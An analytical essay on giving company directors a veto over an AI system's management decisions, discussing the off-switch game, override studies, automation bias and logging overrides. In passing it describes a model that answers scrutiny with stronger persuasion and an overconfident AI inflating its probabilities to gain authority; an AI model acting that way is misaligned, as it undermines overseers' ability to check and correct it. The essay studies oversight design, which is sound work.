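She has so much room for error because the plan is barely worth carrying out. If it had a 95% chance of success, the system alone would earn $8.5 million on average, and the same director would reduce this to about $6.4 million. She would improve the result only if she were wrong less than 9.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show him a big red off switch.

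They also derive a general condition for cases where the robot's estimate of the plan's value follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The benefit of waiting is

σ²·k − |μ|·C

Here μ is the plan's expected value and σ² is the variance of the estimate, a measure of the robot's uncertainty. C is the probability that the human reverses what the robot would otherwise have done, and k measures how much more readily she allows a plan as its value to her rises. A veto is therefore most useful when the decision is close, the robot is very uncertain and the human's choice depends heavily on how good the plan is. If she stops plans more or less at random, k is near zero and only the expected loss from her reversals remains.

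Two of the model's assumptions favour a veto. One is that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under the model's formula for human error, if our director had a 27% chance of blocking a good closure, she would have only a 12% chance of allowing a bad one, because a bad one matters twice as much. The average result would then be $4.4 million.

The other assumption is that the human always reviews the plan before it takes effect. Under the manufacturer's veto, the plant closes unless the directors object. If the director with the 30% error rate studies only one closure in ten and lets the rest through, the average result falls from $3.1 million to $1.21 million, hardly more than the system earns alone.

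In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of the human's interests has no reason to wait for her if it thinks she might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the robot learns about her preferences from what she communicates: if she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences. But making a system more uncertain than the evidence justifies also has a drawback. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is too inefficient to be useful. The manufacturer should therefore put the veto in its own procedures, where it doesn't depend on how confident the system is.

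### When corrections outweigh the damage

In the closure example, a director who stops a mistake has automatically made the right decision. Other decisions have more than two options. If she rejects the system's choice of chief executive, she has to find somebody else, who may be no better. A more general test needs five quantities:

- p is the share of the system's decisions that are right.
- d is the share of its errors that the directors veto.
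- f is the share of its right decisions that they veto.
- r is the probability that their own choice is right after they veto an error.
- s is the probability that their own choice is right after they veto a right decision, since a question can have more than one good answer.

The veto changes the share of right decisions by

(1 − p)·d·r − p·f·(1 − s)

The part before the minus sign counts the errors the directors correct, and the part after it counts the right decisions they change to wrong ones.

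In the earlier example, directors stop five of a system's ten errors and nine of its 90 right decisions. If r is 0.6 and s is 0.3, they correct, on average, three of the five errors but replace 6.3 of the nine right decisions with wrong ones. The veto therefore lowers accuracy from 90% to 86.7%.

If the directors caught half the errors, they could veto at most about 4.8% of the right decisions and still break even. The table repeats the calculation for other systems. Its last column shows how much more harmful an error must be than a right decision that is vetoed for the veto to be worthwhile.

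| System's accuracy (p) | Change in accuracy if the directors veto 10% of right decisions | Largest share of right decisions they can veto without lowering accuracy | How many times as much as a spoilt right decision a caught error must matter, if they veto 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +4.1 points | 18.4% | 0.5 |
| 80% | +0.4 points | 10.7% | 0.9 |
| 90% | −3.3 points | 4.8% | 2.1 |
| 95% | −5.2 points | 2.3% | 4.4 |
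| 98% | −6.3 points | 0.9% | 11.4 |

The directors can't keep up with a better system just by becoming stricter, because stricter directors veto more right decisions as well as more errors. They have to get better at telling the two apart. With a system that is right 90% of the time, they must be at least 10.5 times as likely to veto an error as a right decision, but the directors in the example are only five times as likely.

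Accuracy doesn't measure how much each mistake costs. If each error the directors correct saves the company $30 million and each right decision they spoil costs it $10 million, then over 100 decisions by a 90% accurate system, the veto saves $90 million and costs $63 million. The company is $27 million better off, even though the directors spoil more decisions than they correct. With a 98% accurate system, the same veto would lose money, because to break even, each corrected error would have to save 11.4 times what a spoiled decision costs, and here it saves only three times as much.

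This suggests a one-way veto. The manufacturer could let its directors stop a closure but not order one that the system had rejected. They could then prevent a mistaken closure, which is hard to undo, and at worst they would keep a failing plant open until someone reviewed it again.

The company has no plant-closure figures to put into the formula, but studies of more routine decisions give some idea of how well people choose what to override.

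### What happened when people overrode the system

The best-known field study, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers but let managers overrule its recommendations. An early version, which covered 131 locations, found that the test improved the match between workers and jobs, since the people hired stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often overruled the test ended up with worse hires.

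A manager who meets an applicant may learn something that the test can't measure. If managers had mostly overruled the test for that reason, those who overruled it more often should have hired better people. They did not, and Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many managers overruled it because they were biased or mistaken. However, the managers chose for themselves how often to overrule the test, so those who did so more often may have differed in other ways too.

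In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), a car-parts retailer tested the effect of letting its merchants, the staff responsible for its products, override a data-driven tool. Their overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions, by nearly 6%. But the merchants added value with products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had less past data on them.

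The results for judges vary even more. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined American bail decisions in which judges overrode an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked more than the other judges did, and to react less to striking recent events.

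Each judge hears many cases, so a court system could use such results to decide which judges should have more freedom. But the manufacturer closes too few plants to identify its best directors this way.

People may also fail to notice the errors that matter most. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people made predictions using recommendations from an algorithm or another person. Participants were more willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations, which fits earlier findings on acceptance. But they were less likely to intervene when those recommendations were least accurate, so letting them make adjustments made the final predictions worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the opposite, that people are more likely to intervene when recommendations are worse.

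The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these experiments didn't test a veto, but the pattern matches what we would expect from the formula.

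People sometimes override a system for reasons that it could have anticipated. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a project at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where a system recommends box sizes to warehouse packers. Researchers identified the orders on which a packer was more likely than not to overrule the system, and changed the recommendations for them. This reduced departures from the recommendations by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Both the advice and the packers who rejected it had therefore contributed to the time lost to overrides.

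Overall, these studies count against letting people freely override a system that makes routine decisions well. The case for a veto is stronger when a system makes an absurd mistake. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall that unsupervised pricing algorithms once priced a textbook at $23 million. Another pricing failure put thousands of products on sale at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone would have blocked these prices, with little risk of blocking sensible ones by mistake. But a simple price limit would also have caught them, without anyone having to watch.

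A wrong decision to close a plant will probably come with a plausible forecast that underestimates next year's orders, so it is unlikely to look absurd. But the system has few past closures to learn from, which makes closures more like the car-parts retailer's growing products than its established ones. The evidence from routine decisions therefore gives the manufacturer good reason to worry about its directors' judgement, but doesn't show that they would do worse than the system.

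### Why people let errors through

A veto that nobody uses does not affect accuracy. In the formula, both d and f are zero, so the directors neither correct errors nor spoil right decisions. The veto may still do harm if the company takes more risks because it believes somebody is checking.

People often don't use a veto because they have too many decisions to review. At the insurer Cigna, an algorithm picked out claims in which the treatment wasn't on an approved list for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors rejected them in batches without opening the patient's file. IMD quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." That is a fifth of a second per claim, which is too short for doctors to use their medical training.

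Reviewers at AI companies face the same problem on a far larger scale. Managers at the online retailer Zalando might face it too. According to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, algorithms set the vast majority of prices there, while managers monitor them and can override them. If nobody can look at every decision, the company has to choose which ones people see. If it leaves that choice to the system, people are unlikely to see the mistakes the system is confident about.

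The manufacturer's directors don't have this problem with closures, but they may still suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a pilot study in which participants followed 62% of an AI's wrong recommendations. They followed its correct recommendations more often, so they weren't simply obeying it. But when the AI supported its recommendations with predicted outcomes, participants followed 70.9% of the wrong ones.

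If directors behaved like this, d would be at most 0.38 without the predictions and 0.29 with them. With a system that is 90% accurate and the other figures from the earlier example, they could veto at most 3.6% of its right decisions without the predictions, and 2.8% with them, before the veto lowered accuracy.

### When explanations make matters worse

An obvious remedy is for the system to explain its reasoning so that people can find the flaws. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the study, 228 people screened 48 entries, making 3,002 decisions on whether an entry should advance. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw its recommendation with written reasons.

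The reasons made people more likely to follow the recommendation but didn't improve their decisions. An earlier paper on the experiment, Lane and colleagues' *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that adding reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a factual criterion. When it rejected one on a matter of judgement, screeners who saw reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. Reasons affected experts in the same way as other screeners.

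That is discouraging for the manufacturer, whose directors need a veto mainly for matters of judgement. The consultancy Okoone, which summarised a later version of the study, adds that screeners made the same decision as the AI about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 54% of the time when they worked alone.

The versions differ on how useful the AI was. In the 2025 conference paper, screeners did better with either kind of AI help than without any. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the latest version, only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. With reasons added, screeners rejected more entries that an expert panel thought should advance. The researchers blame the explanations for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". However, they judged quality by the panel's opinion, and the panel may also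 have missed some good ideas.

GPT-4 is an old model. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they may also justify their mistakes more convincingly.

Lane and colleagues also recorded the screeners' mouse clicks and found that those who looked more closely at rejections on factual grounds overruled the AI more often, especially when it had given reasons. This doesn't prove that looking closely caused the overrides, because screeners who already had doubts may have clicked more. Still, reasons are plausibly more useful to people who check them than to people who only read them.

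People often decide that checking an AI's answer isn't worth the effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which participants could check an AI's answer about a text either by reading the text or by working through the AI's summary and explanation. The two methods were equally hard, and participants tended to accept the answer without checking it. A director given a 200-page justification for a plant closure could do the same, even if the company meant to be open.

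### Who sets the options

A director can study a proposal carefully and still have little control over the decision, because the system chose what to show her. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to this case. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even if managers must still approve the result.

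Suppose the manufacturer's system compares all six plants and recommends closing the oldest. The directors ask whether closing another plant would be better, find that it wouldn't, and let the closure go ahead. They have checked the answer properly, but the list of options didn't include selling the plant or running it on a single shift. A poor list lowers r in the formula, because directors who rejected the proposal would have to choose from it.

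The wording matters as well, because the system could describe the same plan as protecting 3,400 jobs or as ending 600. Park cites long-standing research showing that such framing influences people's choices, as does making one option the default. A veto always makes the system's decision the default, so directors would have to overcome that influence every time they used it.

They could ask the system to argue for keeping the plant open. Park doubts that this is always enough, because the company that supplies a model has already trained it towards certain values, and its customers can't undo that training by changing their instructions. He compared versions of an open model from before and after this training, and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. Leading commercial models were at least about as rigid. The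 training also changed how much weight the model gave to different groups, such as employees or shareholders.

Park uses a standard measure of the distance between probabilities to estimate how hard a recommendation is to reverse. A model that recommends one option 90% of the time has to move 0.51 units to reach even odds, while a model that recommends it 99% of the time has to move 1.61 units, about three times as far. Before relying on a system, the manufacturer could run a simple version of this test by describing a plant that plainly ought to stay open and checking whether the recommendation changes.

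Some of this rigidity is deliberate. Suppliers train models to refuse harmful or dishonest requests, and a board shouldn't be able to remove those refusals by arguing with the system. But a director who gets the same answer five times may count it as five pieces of evidence, when the repetition only shows how the supplier trained the model.

Arguing with the system can also backfire. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research in which professionals tried to check a model's output and the model responded with stronger attempts to persuade them. A director would probably learn more from someone who had worked on the question without the system.

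### What makes a veto real

A director can fairly be held answerable for a veto if she has time and information and can use it without risking her own position. These conditions can also help her use the veto well, but only if they make her better at telling the AI's errors from its correct decisions.

Time is the easiest to provide, because the manufacturer closes few plants. The company could start the veto period when the directors receive the underlying data rather than when the system announces its decision. It could also let any director pause a closure for a month without vetoing it, as she could if the closure needed her approval. A pause would delay some good closures, but that usually costs far less than closing a viable plant.

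More time won't help a director who spends it rereading the system's report. In the off-switch game, the human's choice is useful because it gives the robot new information about the plan's value. A director who has seen only the system's summary has little to add, so her veto is likely to reflect her mood or her general attitude to closures. She needs to talk to the plant manager, call a few customers and perhaps pay for a forecast from someone who hasn't seen the system's figures.

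The order in which she does this may matter too. Okoone suggests that reviewers record their own assessment before they see the AI's. If the director writes down that the plant should stay open and then changes her mind, she at least has to ask herself what persuaded her. This is reasonable, but companies should test it before they rely on it, because a sensible design may not improve decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system designed to help people weigh evidence for and against their options. Its users took longer than people who received only recommendations or no help, but their decisions were no better.

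For a veto to help, directors must also want to find out what is wrong. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as lenders who used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or people who weren't white, participants were more likely to override it, even though its recommendation was more profitable. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment tended to ask for the predictions and avoid the explanations. If the manufacturer pays its directors a bonus for the savings from a closure, they too may prefer not to know how the system chose the plant.

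A director can be punished for a veto in subtler ways than losing a bonus. If she stops a closure and the plant loses money for two more years, everybody knows it was her fault, but nobody finds out if she stays silent and the company closes a plant that would have recovered. A cautious director will therefore let most decisions stand, including some she thinks are wrong. IMD recommends that companies make clear that they value appropriate overrides and don't punish them. For the manufacturer, this would mean judging a veto by what the director knew at the time and asking her to justify staying silent on the same basis.

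Protecting every veto would go too far. The director who championed the plant ten years ago might use his veto to save his reputation, which is what the defenders of full delegation fear. The company could bar directors with a personal stake in a plant from vetoing its closure, but still let them give evidence to the other directors.

To check whether all this has worked, the manufacturer could slip flawed proposals in among the genuine ones, as some researchers recommend for AI companies. This would help it estimate how many errors its directors catch. But directors who rejected everything would get a perfect score, so the company would also have to include proposals that independent experts had judged sound and count how many of those the directors rejected.

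## Can logged overrides improve the system?

If the manufacturer's directors stop a closure because the council has offered a cheaper lease, they save one plant, but the system could make the same mistake at another plant next year. Supporters of logged overrides want the company to correct the system as well as the decision.

The strongest version of the proposal treats each override as a sign that the system lacked a fact or misread one of the company's aims. A veto that lowers accuracy this year could then be worth keeping, because the company would go on benefiting from every error it traced and fixed. The company could also use the log to decide how much authority to give the system, widening it where directors rarely find anything to correct and narrowing it where they often do.

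### From a veto to a revised system

The company needs five pieces of information about each override. This table fills them in for the lease, with invented details.

| What the directors record | Example |
|---|---|
| The system's proposal | Close the plant and save $4 million a year |
| The information available | The system had the accounts and order book; only a director had the council's letter |
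| The reason for the override | The lower rent removes most of the saving |
| The replacement | Keep the plant open for three years on the new lease |
| The later outcome | Rent, orders and costs over those three years |

Someone other than the director who vetoed the closure then reviews the case, checking whether the council really made the offer, whether the system lacked that information, and whether the offer was a good enough reason to keep the plant. The reviewer should judge the veto by what people knew at the time, even if the plant later fails.

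If she finds that the system lacked a fact, engineers can give it access to the lease negotiations. If she finds that it misread an aim, for instance by giving no weight to jobs in the town, the owners, not the engineers, should decide how to correct it. If she finds that the director was wrong, the system should stay as it is.

Before using a revised system, the company should test it on earlier cases, including those the old version got right. For example, a system with new instructions about leases might start to keep any plant whose council sends a friendly letter. The company should also change one thing at a time and keep the old version, so it can tell which change caused a problem and undo it.

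### What hospitals found in override comments

Hospitals provide the best evidence that logged overrides can improve a system. Their record systems show doctors and nurses automatic alerts, such as a warning that a patient's potassium is low. Staff can override an alert and type a reason. Overriding a warning is less drastic than vetoing an AI's decision, but it leaves a similar record.

Partners HealthCare in Boston had collected these reasons for audits, but nobody was using them to look for faults until a student researcher noticed that some of the comments sounded furious. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then examined the 120 alert rules that had attracted at least ten comments each. They compared a sample of comments with the patients' charts and the logic of the rule. Sixty-two rules were broken, meaning that they had fired at least once against their own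 logic. Another 13 ignored something important in the chart. Together these made up more than a quarter of all the rules in use.

One alert was meant to warn doctors about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. After the hospitals fixed it, the number of alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. One doctor had replied "you are stupid" to another alert, which recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking one called carvedilol. The rule didn't recognise that class of drug.

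Aaron and colleagues also tested ways to find faulty rules without reading everything. When they ranked rules by how often staff commented on them, only eight of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 or so they would expect from a random order. When they ranked rules by the share of comments containing irritated words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had a fault. This suggests that a company looking for faulty rules would learn more from the reasons staff log for their vetoes than from the number of vetoes.

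In *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe, in ten steps, Clickbusters, a competitive programme for reviewing alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Volunteers studied an alert's logic and history, sampled cases in which staff had overridden it, read the staff's comments and checked the medical evidence. They discussed possible changes with the people affected, built the new version in a test environment, and monitored it after release.

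In two rounds of a programme in 2020, 24 volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They modified 42, turned off 10 and left 32 unchanged. Staff then saw about 71,000 fewer alerts each week, a 15% reduction. But one unnecessary alert accounted for 57% of that reduction, and McCoy and colleagues didn't measure whether patients did any better. According to VUMC (2022), the programme's sponsors or a clinical committee decided whether to make the recommended changes, so a doctor who disliked an alert couldn't remove it alone.

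These successes depend on conditions that a board mostly lacks. A hospital reviewer can look up whether a patient was taking carvedilol, and the same rule fires again the next week, so the hospital soon finds out whether the fix worked. A board has no similar record to show whether the manufacturer should have closed its oldest plant.

Hospital records also show that a badly kept log is of little use. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 38% of them and chose "physician approved override" from a menu for another 43%. Fewer than one in 200 had a typed reason, and 68% of those were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". The manufacturer's directors would have far more time to write a proper reason, but they could still give a vague one such as "strategic considerations".

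Even when someone gives an honest reason for an override, the system may not have made an error. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure, most often because they planned to measure it again. They wanted better information before acting. A director might likewise veto a closure to gain a month to learn more. A company that treated every such override as a correction would train its system to change recommendations that may have been right.

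### Learning from packers and Wikipedia editors

A company can also learn from overrides by predicting them. Alibaba predicted which box recommendations its packers would probably disobey, and changed the recommendations for those orders. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. They distinguish information deviations, where the packer knows something that leads to a better solution, from complexity deviations, where the instructions are hard to follow exactly. For example, an algorithm might calculate that the items just fit into a small box, but a packer in a hurry can't find the arrangement.

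Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. On the targeted orders, packers departed from the new algorithm less often than from the old one, and they worked faster. Speed is a measure of success separate from obedience to the algorithm.

Without such a measure, this method could be dangerous in a boardroom. A system that learns to predict vetoes can avoid them by proposing whatever the directors already want. There would be fewer vetoes, but the directors would lose the disagreement that made the system useful.

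Wikipedia's experience suggests that a company should also collect objections from people who have no veto. In 2010 Wikipedia introduced ClueBot, a program that automatically removes vandalism. *The rise of the bot boss*, from the University of Colorado Boulder, describes a study of the weeks of public debate before ClueBot was approved. Contributors couldn't change the program, but they could complain to a committee, which took their objections to the developers. The developers refined the program's rules, limited its authority and created ways to appeal its decisions. Over time, its error rate fell.

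The university gives no figures for that fall, and other improvements may have contributed to it. Still, the process let the people affected by ClueBot's mistakes report them. If only the manufacturer's directors can add to the log, it won't include errors that they miss but a plant manager or machinist would notice.

### A rule for adjusting the system's authority

A company with a good log could review the system's authority once a year by discussion. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a mathematical rule that adjusts it continuously. The rule combines the AI's proposal with one from an independently validated process, which he calls the reference:

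decision = α × AI's proposal + (1 − α) × reference proposal

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.25, and the AI proposes investing $10 million while the reference process recommends $4 million, the company invests $5.5 million.

To set α, the organisation keeps a list of possible conditions, such as strong or weak demand, and a probability for each. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which combines what it believed before with the new evidence. The rule then chooses the weight that promises the best long-run result after subtracting penalties for financial risk, for departing from the reference and for the cost of intervening. Another penalty grows with what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

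Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H measures, from 0 to 1, how uncertain the organisation is about the conditions it faces. D measures how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the loss it expects. The uncertainty penalty is multiplied by α, so it is zero if the AI has no authority.

Oddly, the formula can reduce the penalty on the AI's authority when a disaster seems almost certain. Suppose weak demand would cost the manufacturer $10 million, strong demand would cost it nothing, and its beliefs have been stable. If it thinks weak demand has a 40% chance, H is 0.97, C is 4 and the Belief-at-Risk penalty is 3.9. If it is 99% sure of weak demand, C rises to 9.9 but H falls to 0.08, so the penalty falls to 0.8. Dixon doesn't regard the exact formula as essential, and a company could replace it.

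The rule is attractive partly because an AI can't gain authority just by reporting more confidence in its recommendation. But the organisation bases its beliefs partly on probabilities the AI supplies, so an overconfident AI could still gain unwarranted authority. For example, it could lower H and C by putting the chance of strong demand at 99% instead of 70%.

Dixon tested the rule on simulated financial markets. The table gives average annual growth over 500 runs for each kind of AI.

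| Quality of the AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The rule prevented most of the damage when a fragile AI failed, but gave up about a third of the growth that a perfect AI would have produced. Dixon also compared the rule with five simpler policies, and it scored best with three of four kinds of AI. That score includes penalties similar to those the rule is designed to minimise, which gives the rule an advantage. On investment performance alone, its average rank was no better than that of a simple policy based on the AI's reported confidence.

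This rule suits investments because a company can invest any amount and soon learn how the investment performed, but the manufacturer can't close a quarter of a plant. It could translate α into a practical limit, such as the largest sum the system may commit without approval. It would still need a reference process whose quality it had already established, and it has none for plant closures.

### The outcomes nobody sees

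Even a carefully kept log can only show the outcome of the decision that was carried out, which is known as the selective labels problem. If directors veto a plant closure, the company learns how the plant does when it stays open, but not what closing it would have achieved.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) uses American child abuse hotlines to explain the problem. A call worker decides whether a social worker should visit the family. If nobody visits, the records don't show what an investigation would have found. A system trained on these records therefore learns about the families that call workers selected for a visit, who may differ greatly from the rest.

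The same thing would happen with closures. Imagine that a system recommends closing ten plants at various companies. The boards veto the closure of the four with the best prospects, and three of those recover. Of the six that close, only one would have recovered. Judging by the vetoed cases alone, 75% of such plants recover, but the true figure is 40%. A system that learned from these vetoes would recommend far too few closures.

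Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving extra weight to the few observed cases that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* why this often fails. If experts always decide a certain kind of case the same way, there are no observed cases of that kind to weight.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the experts' agreement as evidence. Their method trains a model to predict what the experts will decide. It then selects the cases in which the model predicts the decision with near certainty, and checks that this certainty doesn't come from just one or two experts. The system learns from the experts' decisions in those cases and from observed outcomes in all others.

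In simulations based on emergency patients' vital signs, the method ranked a patient who needed priority above one who didn't 86% of the time, up from 80%. It still did slightly better than a system trained on outcomes alone when half of the simulated experts turned away every woman. When all of them did, its ranking accuracy fell to 60%, because it treated their shared prejudice as knowledge.

A board would struggle to use this method. Directors discuss a closure before deciding, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately. They also make too few decisions for a model to learn which ones they would always make the same way.

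Companies that make many small decisions can test overrides more directly. In an experiment covering 32,000 products in 12 countries, Huelden and colleagues blocked some of managers' price changes to see how the algorithm's own prices performed. To protect the business, they blocked only changes that were predicted to perform poorly. Angelova and colleagues assessed bail judges' overrides despite some missing outcomes, but they had many judges and cases to compare. The manufacturer can't ignore its directors' vetoes at random and close plants to measure the results.

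### Four records a year

Suppose the system makes 40 top-management decisions a year and the directors veto 10% of them, producing four records. If a reviewer finds three of the four vetoes justified, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of justified vetoes runs from 19% to 99%, so the company has learned almost nothing about how good its directors' vetoes are. If the pattern continues for five years, with 15 of 20 justified, the interval is still 51% to 91%. By then the company will probably have replaced the system, and most of the records will be about an old version.

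It would take even longer to justify removing the veto. To be 95% confident that a system makes errors in fewer than 5% of its decisions, the company would need to see 59 consecutive decisions without an error. At 40 decisions a year, that takes about 18 months, if errors are obvious immediately. If the company closes one plant a decade, 59 closures would take 590 years. Counting supplier contracts and office moves as well would shorten the wait, but a system that chooses suppliers well may still choose the wrong plants to close.

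Small numbers matter less when looking for particular faults. Aaron and colleagues needed only one confirmed case to classify a rule as broken. Similarly, the manufacturer can learn from a single well-documented veto that the system has no access to lease offers, and can fix that without a statistical test. It should therefore have people read its four records closely, as hospitals do with theirs, rather than train a model on them.

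### How a log can teach prejudice

Treating vetoes as corrections is risky when the directors are biased. Suppose the system proposes 100 men and 100 women for promotion, all equally good, and the directors veto 5% of the men and 15% of the women. A model trained on this log would learn that a woman's promotion has an 85% chance of going through and a man's has a 95% chance. If the company then told the system to propose only people with at least a 90% chance, it would stop proposing women.

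The company might mistake the result for progress, because the overall veto rate falls from 10% to 5% when there are no women among the candidates. The directors' vetoes no longer look discriminatory because the system screens out women before the directors see the names.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' method offers some protection here. With the 95% threshold they used in their simulations, it wouldn't treat the directors' decisions about women as settled, because the directors approve only 85% of women. But their approval rate for men is right at the threshold. If it were slightly higher, the system could learn to approve men automatically while still judging women by their results.

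A reviewer who reads one veto at a time may also miss the pattern. The directors could give a plausible reason for rejecting each woman, such as too little experience abroad, and overlook the same gap in men. To detect this, the company would have to compare how often the directors rejected men and women with the same shortcomings. At four vetoes a year, that would take decades, so the company would learn more by giving reviewers identical files under men's and women's names.

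### Writing for the record

Recording vetoes may change how often directors use them. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes a case from a brief by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy caseloads and little guidance. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they drew attention from their superiors.

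Advisers had an incentive to go along with the algorithm, because only an override created something that a manager might have to explain. An ordinary override log gives directors the same incentive. Their written reasons might also be disclosed in a lawsuit, so they may prefer to stay silent or ask a lawyer to write something harmless.

The manufacturer could reduce this imbalance by having directors record a reason for every decision, including those they let stand, which would produce 40 records a year instead of four. Directors could also note doubts that weren't strong enough for a veto. A reviewer would want to know if three of them had privately worried about the same sales forecast, even if none had vetoed a decision. But directors could easily end up writing the same stock reason for all 36 decisions they let stand.

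Low override rates are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The same article mentions VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of further domestic violence. An audit found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. They may have agreed because the system was usually right, or because they had stopped forming their own opinions.

The override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the system or the people. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, reviewed about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Dashboards showed a sharp rise in overrides of one alert about isolating infectious patients in April 2023, but not the cause. Specialists found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews suggested that one cause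 was the hospitals' decision to stop requiring masks for everybody.

Several of the most frequently overridden alerts at Mayo also existed to satisfy regulators, so the hospitals had a reason to keep them even though staff overrode them at least 86% of the time. The hospitals could learn from a high override rate that staff found an alert unhelpful, but not whether it could be removed.

### Evidence beyond the log

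The manufacturer can make the log more informative by adding evidence that doesn't depend on which decisions the directors chose to veto. It first needs independent reviewers, who shouldn't report to the directors or to the system's supplier. Two reviewers should judge each case separately before discussing it. They should see what was known at the time, but not the outcome or the director's name.

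Planted test cases help explain a falling veto rate. Suppose that directors justifiably veto four real decisions in one year and two in the next. If they catch 80% of the planted errors in the first year but only 40% in the second, the system probably made about five real errors each year (4 ÷ 0.8 and 2 ÷ 0.4), and the directors have become less attentive. With only ten planted cases a year, though, a fall from eight catches to four could be due to chance. Adding ten fake proposals to 40 real ones would also be a heavy burden on a board.

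Another option is for a second group of people to make the same decisions without seeing the system's proposals. If the directors let 36 of 40 decisions stand but the second group agrees with only 28, reviewers have 12 disagreements to study instead of four vetoes. The comparison also suggests how much the proposals sway the directors, although the second group may disagree more often because it is less well informed. A group with a good record could eventually supply the reference that Dixon's rule needs. Keeping such a group would also preserve the company's ability to make these decisions itself if the system ever has to be switched off.

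Outcome audits can recover some of the information lost to selective labels. Every proposal contains forecasts that the company can check later. If the plant stays open, the company can compare the plant's orders with the system's prediction. If it closes, the company can check the predictions for severance costs and customers kept. With five forecasts per decision, 40 decisions a year provide 200 checks. The directors should also write down their own forecasts so that the company can compare them with the system's.

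Accurate forecasts don't prove that a decision was right. A system could predict the savings and job losses from a closure perfectly and give the job losses far too little weight. Forecasts about the same plant also tend to be wrong together, so checking 200 of them provides less evidence than checking 200 independent forecasts.

All this costs money and takes up senior people's time, which defenders of full delegation could reasonably count against the veto. But the company would need most of the same evidence to justify having no veto, because without second opinions, test cases or audits it would have no good way to know whether the system was making mistakes.

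### Which moral complaints a log could answer

A log could help most in assigning blame fairly. If it records when a director received the data, what else she asked for and how long she had, it can help distinguish a director who neglected her duty from one who never had a chance to do it. But it can also be used against her. An entry that she "received the full analysis" looks like proof of control, even if the analysis was 200 pages long and arrived the evening before the deadline.

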